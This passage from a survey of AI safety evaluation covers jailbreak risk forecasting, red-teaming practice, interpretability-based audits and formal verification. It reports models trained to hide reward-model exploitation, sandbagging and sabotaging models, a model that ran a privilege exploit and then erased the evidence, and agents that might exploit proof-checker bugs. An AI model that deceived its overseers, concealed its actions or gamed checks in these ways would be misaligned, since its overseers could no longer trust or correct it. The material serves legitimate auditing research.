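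| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from a small part of them and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

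These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a problem may appear, but too rough to support a precise limit on risk. Most of them predicted the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, because researchers can calculate that directly from the model. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

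With only ten scores, an unusual sample can shift the whole forecast line, and the sample may be too small to show how the most extreme cases behave. The experiments covered increases in the number of queries of up to about a thousandfold, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries resemble the sample, but attackers change their approach when something fails. The sample might not reveal a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase, because queries without the phrase could all have an elicitation probability near zero. And if a model detects that the sample is a test, the forecast applies only to its behaviour in tests.

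Some of these problems get smaller after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and updating the forecast as it rises, which would give the developer time to act before the first serious failure.

### Agents that search for failures

Forecasts estimate how often a failure will occur, but not what triggers it. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how the research organisation Transluce uses AI agents to find these triggers. A tool called Docent first turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into detailed criteria that experts can check. Transluce then trains an investigator agent by rewarding it for finding situations in which the target model's response meets those criteria.

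If a behaviour is very rare, an investigator agent would almost never be rewarded for finding it and so couldn't learn. Transluce instead bases the reward on a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, so the agent is rewarded for getting closer. In one case, an investigator played an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves. Researchers can change one feature of such a conversation at a time to see which features matter. They also use investigator agents in trials where someone has planted a flaw in a model.

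As Schwettmann points out, finding such a situation doesn't show how likely it is in real use. To estimate that, researchers need records of real conversations or realistic simulated users. The situations the agent finds can't go into Jones and colleagues' formula either, because it needs queries that represent real use. An agent that tries only conversations will also miss any weakness that depends on a file or a tool.

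### Does testing the model miss the rest?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming has become too narrow. It grew out of Prussian war games, and armies and intelligence agencies later used it to challenge their own assumptions. According to the paper, AI companies mostly attack a finished model, but many failures come from earlier decisions or from how the model interacts with people and other software.

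Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later teams would examine the training data, suppliers' code, staff incentives and what happens when an update fails. Teams would continue to test the model alongside this work, using the findings from each to guide the other. They also want a shared system for reporting flaws, since a weakness in one model may affect others.

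The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests support their argument. A team that only tried to jailbreak Claude wouldn't have found the configuration error that left those tests connected to the internet. Developers have begun to look beyond single conversations. For example, OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and harmful projects that a user splits into harmless-looking steps.

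The best argument for narrow tests is that other people can repeat them. FAR.AI could compare four developers because it ran the same attacks on all of them under the same conditions. Two teams reviewing a company's incentives might reach different conclusions, with no obvious way to tell which is right. Majumdar and colleagues accept that their plan needs organisational change and new tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. A broad review is probably most useful for choosing what to test. A question such as "what if the test network is connected to the internet?" can then become a narrow test with a clear result.

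### What a red-team report must state

A developer that cites red-teaming as evidence of safety should publish enough for readers to judge the search as well as its result:

- **Coverage:** which version of the system the team attacked, which safeguards were on, and which harms, languages and tools it left out.
- **Effort:** the hours, attempts and computing time, including unsuccessful work, with the success rate at several levels of effort.
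- **Attacker skill:** the testers' experience and access, compared with those of the attackers in the threat model.
- **Stopping rule:** when the team planned to stop, and whether it kept to the plan.
- **Retest:** whether the team tried old attacks, variations and new methods on the repaired system, and whether anything changed afterwards.

Developers can easily overlook the effect of their rule for when to stop red-teaming. If a team finds one new jailbreak a week on average, it would find none in about 37% of weeks by chance. A developer that stops after the first week without one therefore has a 75% chance of stopping within three weeks, even if its safeguards haven't improved.

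With these details, readers can work out how strong a claim the evidence supports. If eight experienced testers each spend 40 hours on a system and none succeeds, up to 31% of similar attackers could succeed in that time, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes that the eight worked independently and are typical of the attackers the developer expects. The result would support the claim that the system is hard to break in a week, but not the claim that a large group of determined attackers would fail.

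## What can looking inside a model show?

People who attack a system from outside learn only what it does in the situations they try. Someone with access to the model can also examine the computations behind an answer, and might find a dangerous tendency that no test has triggered. Developers already look for such tendencies. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. A tool that puts a model's internal state into words described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Establishing whether such a description is true is much harder than producing it.

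### From activations to claims

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, and the model uses the final ones to choose its next token. The lists in between are called activations, and a 1,000-token conversation in a model with 36 layers produces 36,000 of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

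A probe is a simple formula that looks for one property. To build a probe for deception, researchers record activations while a model gives answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then fit weights that separate the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the activation, and the w's and b are the fitted weights. A high score on a new answer is evidence that its activation resembles those from deceptive answers.

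A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without labelled examples and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so a strong "AI regulation" feature is evidence that the model is representing that subject. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps, and features are sometimes hard to label.

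Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one set's activations from the other's, and add the difference to the model's activations while it writes. If the model's behaviour changes, the added difference can influence that behaviour.

Newer tools put activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a model beat every other interpretability method it was compared with at uncovering what secret-keeping models were hiding. One drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. A natural language autoencoder works without a question. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards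 descriptions that allow a close match, which researchers measure like this:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description with a good reconstruction score can still contain false claims. For example, the tool might falsely claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score to judge whether descriptions are faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were right more often than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, because no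 one has verified answers for claims about what the model was thinking.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true ones. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### Correlation, cause and absence

A tool that only reads activations finds correlations. A deception probe may respond to anything that differed between the honest and deceptive examples it was trained on, including their style. To show that an internal pattern causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes.

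Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write the line after one ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the model's most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

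Adding "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. Neither word names a number, so the edit probably affected how the model represented the reward.

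An intervention tests only the concept that researchers thought to edit, so it can't rule out that the model has other aims nobody looked for. To do that, they would need to know how often their method misses flaws, which they estimate by planting flaws in models and counting how many the method fails to find.

### The first blind auditing game

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it. Marks and colleagues ran the first blind game in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 of these errors, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. Further training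 taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Because the successful teams had the data as well as the interpretability tools, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

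Later experiments suggest that some tools had mainly helped investigators find incriminating documents. Automated investigators could solve the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented study. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and 42% of the time when researchers combined the findings of many runs.

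Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent a natural language autoencoder but no training data, and the agent could still find the root cause. In successful runs, the autoencoder's descriptions labelled the chocolate habit and similar ones as known reward-model biases. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would have missed the most important evidence.

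The first game also had no benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them as decoys alongside models that deliberately underperformed. Investigators classified one in five models correctly. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two in five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing. Probes flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged benign ones. The study had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate detection rates.

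### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, uses an AI investigator instead. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four ways. They trained the model on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, then gave it either weaker or stronger training not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

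The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and may have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and an AI judge counts the run as a success if any of them is right. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
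| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool was black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It has the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, where the model may reveal information it conceals as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied inputs, and without them the tool was no better than chat.

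White-box tools, which use a model's internal computations, did best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. The two strongest beat plain chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. On models trained on conversations and given the weaker training, white-box tools left the success rate unchanged at about 34%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points for one kind of model and 3.8 for the other.

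Black-box tools also failed on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

Even these scores overstate the investigator's accuracy, because an investigator that reports ten suspicions counts as successful even if nine are wrong. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

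### Why a useful tool may not help

A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator detected this behaviour in only one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about policy and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

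Another case illustrates that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. The model tended to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder provided a good clue by showing features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tried the situation that would have exposed the cheating.

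Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators neglected tools or followed false leads. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

Evidence can also get lost in a summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit using only behavioural tests. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but identified only one saboteur in its overall report. The person found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts, and judged neither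 innocent model likely to be a saboteur.

Better investigators might make better use of their tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the problem remained in a later study of natural behaviours that used a stronger investigator.

### Testing explanations by experiment

An explanation of why a model did something implies a prediction about what it would do if the supposed cause were absent. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

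The researchers collected thousands of such cases using an AI agent, which looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that some edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Opus could either judge from the transcript alone or consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

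None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from three AI developers, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools changed the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggest why. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered. Bazzani and Mossing had similar difficulty telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor an improved autoencoder helped much, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

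The test has limits. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because steering would come close to running the experiment itself. The behaviours also had causes that a change of prompt could isolate, so nobody needs an interpretability tool to find them. The researchers argue that failure on this test is still a bad sign for cases nobody can check this way.

They also re-examined successes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess this cause, and the causes in three other published cases, from a description of the behaviour alone.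 Such guesses still need to be confirmed, but Opus's ability to make them weakens the evidence that the tool supplied ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The same kinds of tool had done well in auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because planted flaws leave conspicuous traces. When a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word can show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for anything that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is harder to spot this way because it is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a variable name.

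How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they tried to make the behaviour about equally common across methods, so that differences in detection wouldn't simply reflect how often it appeared. They then trained new models to pick up the quirks from the original models' outputs. An activation oracle led investigators to the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the new ones.

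An auditor relying on the tool's miss rate for the first group would have expected a rate of about 59% for the second, but it was about 84%. One possible explanation is that the original training data had an unnatural style that was absent from the second group's. These models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. More broadly, nobody knows which way of planting a flaw best imitates how one would arise by accident.

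More realistic flaws might help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for realism and finds that meeting them correlates with how easily auditors can detect the behaviour. But its evidence doesn't show that realism itself affects detection, and developers could meet the criteria without making the flaws lifelike.

Researchers can also test a method on natural behaviours they have already confirmed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small, random share of a model's adjustable numbers on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up sooner. They tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable numbers produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them.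 The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to trigger.

Without those two behaviours as controls, the 64% would be hard to interpret. The method still requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Blinded review and negative controls

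A fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, November 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for judging interpretation methods. The first requires a method to be accurate and relevant to its task. The second requires that independent experts be able to review its output, and the third requires that different users understand that output in the same way. The fourth requires success across many datasets, and the fifth requires new experiments that confirm the method's predictions.

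The second tier calls for blinded review with negative controls, which are cases where a reviewer should find nothing. Sanchez and Yu give the example of a heart disease study in which a method proposed genes and gene pairs that might be responsible. Biologists reviewed candidates without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly, which it had ranked in the middle and which were random. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five leading candidates.

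Sanchez and Yu gave two methods for interpreting language models only partial credit on the early tiers and none on the fifth. The grades are weak evidence, since Yu helped develop the methods and the framework grew out of the one used in the heart study. The demand for controls is still sound. An AI auditor could mix descriptions of a suspect model's activations with descriptions from an innocent model and ask reviewers to mark signs of deception without telling them which is which. If reviewers marked both groups equally often, the descriptions would be worthless as evidence of deception.

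Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used a simple version of this check. When they looked for signs that a model knew it was being tested but didn't say so, they also ran their tool on 50 real coding sessions, and it flagged 2.

### What a clean result would require

The case for internal evidence is strongest when a model's behaviour can't be trusted. A model presumably has to represent knowledge somewhere to use it, even if it conceals that knowledge. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to admit it knew a user's gender, although white-box methods found strong signs of it in the activations. Even modest tools can be worthwhile for finding leads like this, because investigators can follow up the leads by other means.

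Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds none. If the audit catches 46.9% of such aims, which is the white-box average on AuditBench's easiest models, the chance falls only to 5.6%. If it catches 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. No current method has a known detection rate for flaws that arise naturally in leading models, so a developer can't do this calculation for them with confidence.

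To support a claim that a model has no flaws, a method would need to pass causal tests like the odd-number experiment. It would also need miss and false alarm rates measured in blind trials, on models with many kinds of flaw and on models without flaws. Even detecting all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, treated as independent samples, would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%, and that limit would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

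The method would also have to cover enough of the model. If a sign of deception appears at 10 of 5,000 tokens and an auditor examines 50 at random, the chance of seeing it is about 10%. Reading every token of a long transcript with a natural language autoencoder takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over stretches of text. Averaging made fabricated passages easier to detect, as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. It also made a secret word harder to find, because the word's signal was concentrated in a few places. An auditor who doesn't know what form a flaw takes would have to search at several scales and in several layers, and report which parts of the model they hadn't examined.

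## What can mathematical proof guarantee?

An auditor who searches most of a model can still miss a flaw in the rest. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has thought to try, but only if people can state exactly what they want to prove. Mathematicians usually can, and they now rely on proofs far too long for anyone to read. Proving that an AI system is safe is much harder, partly because nobody has an exact definition of "safe".

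### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification starts with a specification, the precise statement to be proved. The proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier step by a fixed rule. A program called a checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary written proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in.

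A proof checker needs no mathematical insight. Given "n is divisible by 4" and "every number divisible by 4 is even", it can accept "n is even" from the form of the sentences alone. In Lean, the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel makes these checks. A correct kernel will reject a bad step whether it came from a mistake or an attempt to deceive, and whether a person or software wrote it. People can therefore rely on a proof by trusting the kernel instead of the proof's author.

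This matters more now that AI writes most of the longest proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

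Someone who read one line of the code per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. People have written and vetted Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, over many years.

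On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves exactly the same theorems and that six checkers accepted it.

People still don't understand the proof well. Rubinstein's working guide to it is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which the guide proves outright. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. An overseer might likewise accept that an AI's work is correct without being able to explain why, but only if someone had checked everything the checker relies on.

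### What people still had to verify

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, and a careless Lean version might read:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

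Lean accepts this as a valid statement, but it is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The formal Riemann hypothesis is also short. In words, it reads:

if zeta(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

Readers also need to trust the definition of zeta used in the statement. Experts had written both the definition and the statement for Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit their proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that work more than a year earlier.

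| What could have been wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it in Mathlib |
| The theorem the code proves | Two programs compared it with Mathlib's statement |
| Hidden assumptions | Lean listed the axioms used, and found only its three standard ones |
| The checker | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

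The list of axioms matters because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Malicious code could also interfere with a checker while it runs, so the communities exported the proof as plain data and ran the final checks on that data.

Most statements are harder to verify. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions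 of the most unusual groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

That reasoning works for a famous theorem, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove. It does not carry over to safety claims, because a specification that leaves out a kind of harm is usually easier to prove than one that includes it. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is complete.

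### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the kernel bug.

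In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so they don't quite refute Paulson, but they show that a second checker can catch some errors the first one misses. A checker is less useful if it copies the kernel's design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design.

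Lean's developers then added a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does. It also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and on the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a working program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language and prove that the translation follows the same procedure.

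One worry behind this work was that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But agents have exploited flaws in the scoring of other tests, and AI is now good at finding bugs in checkers, so it makes sense to fix the checkers before this happens.

### Proving facts about a neural network

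A trained neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input number with a range and works out a range that contains every possible output.

Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is smallest when a is small and b is large, and largest when a is large and b is small:

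smallest output = 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

largest output = 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

Both results are positive, so taking the maximum with zero doesn't change them, and the output always lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the specification requires the output to stay below 1.2, these two sums prove that it does for every combination of inputs in those ranges. A million random tests would only give a statistical bound on how often the output violates the specification.

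Interval bounds can be too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose two identical units each output the same value a, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0. But interval bounds treat the two values as unrelated, so one could be 0.4 while the other is 0.6, which gives a range of [−0.2, 0.2]. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the difference stays below 0.1. If a later layer multiplies the result by ten, the range grows to [−2, 2]. In a deep network, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

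One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges and check each one separately. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5, the calculated range for a − a is [−0.1, 0.1], and the same is true if a is between 0.5 and 0.6. Narrowing the result to [−0.01, 0.01] would take 20 pieces. For a network with ten inputs, splitting each into 20 pieces would produce about 10 trillion combinations. Another remedy is to keep track of formulas instead of plain ranges, so that a − a cancels to 0. But each max(0, …) step in a network outputs 0 for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. When the verifier can't tell which case applies, it has to approximate the step or check both cases. With 30 such steps, there could be about a billion combinations.

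### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares programs that do this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks ranging from about 100 parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, to about 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and for some of its tasks programs only had to determine whether changing a single pixel could alter the result. Its inclusion doesn't show that any program could verify it against harder requirements.

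One set of tasks covered vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its two networks had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model that AuditBench's researchers gave hidden behaviours, has about a million times as many parameters.

The requirements were also narrow. For these two transformers, a program had to prove that the network would still classify a particular image correctly if any or all of its pixel values changed by up to 1/255 of their full range. Such a proof covers every change of that size to that image, but doesn't extend to other images. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because changing one word of a request can reverse its meaning, and dangerous requests may look nothing like the ones developers have collected.

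People also have to trust the verifiers, which are large programs and usually don't produce a proof that a small checker could confirm. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, three of the seven programs in the competition gave wrong answers or failed to back up claimed violations, in 62 cases altogether. One program accounted for 55 of them. It searches for violations by sampling, so its claim that a property holds isn't a proof. The best-performing program had no such cases. The organisers' long-term goal is to require checkable proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

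### Compact proofs from interpretability

A verifier that treats a network as millions of unrelated numbers has to check an enormous number of cases, but someone who understands how the network works could write a much shorter proof. For example, a small model trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. Running the model on all of them is feasible and would prove exactly how accurate it is, but a model that reads a page of text has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

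In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to write shorter proofs for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They studied how the models did this, turned their explanations into proofs that accuracy couldn't fall below some level, and compared 102 proof strategies across 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched its workings more closely gave tighter bounds.

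These proofs, called compact proofs, are a demanding test of an explanation because a false explanation won't yield a valid proof of high accuracy. By contrast, the descriptions a natural language autoencoder produces can sound right and still be false. An incomplete explanation can still yield a valid proof, because the proof allows for the worst that the unexplained parts could do.

That allowance also makes the method hard to scale. A model's calculations include many small irregularities that follow no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to assume that they all shift the result in the worst direction, even if they mostly cancel out in practice, so the errors add up much as they do with interval bounds. Gross and colleagues identified this as a central obstacle. Their proofs concerned accuracy on a task with an exact right answer, which most safety questions don't have.

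### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proof for whole AI systems. Their approach has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

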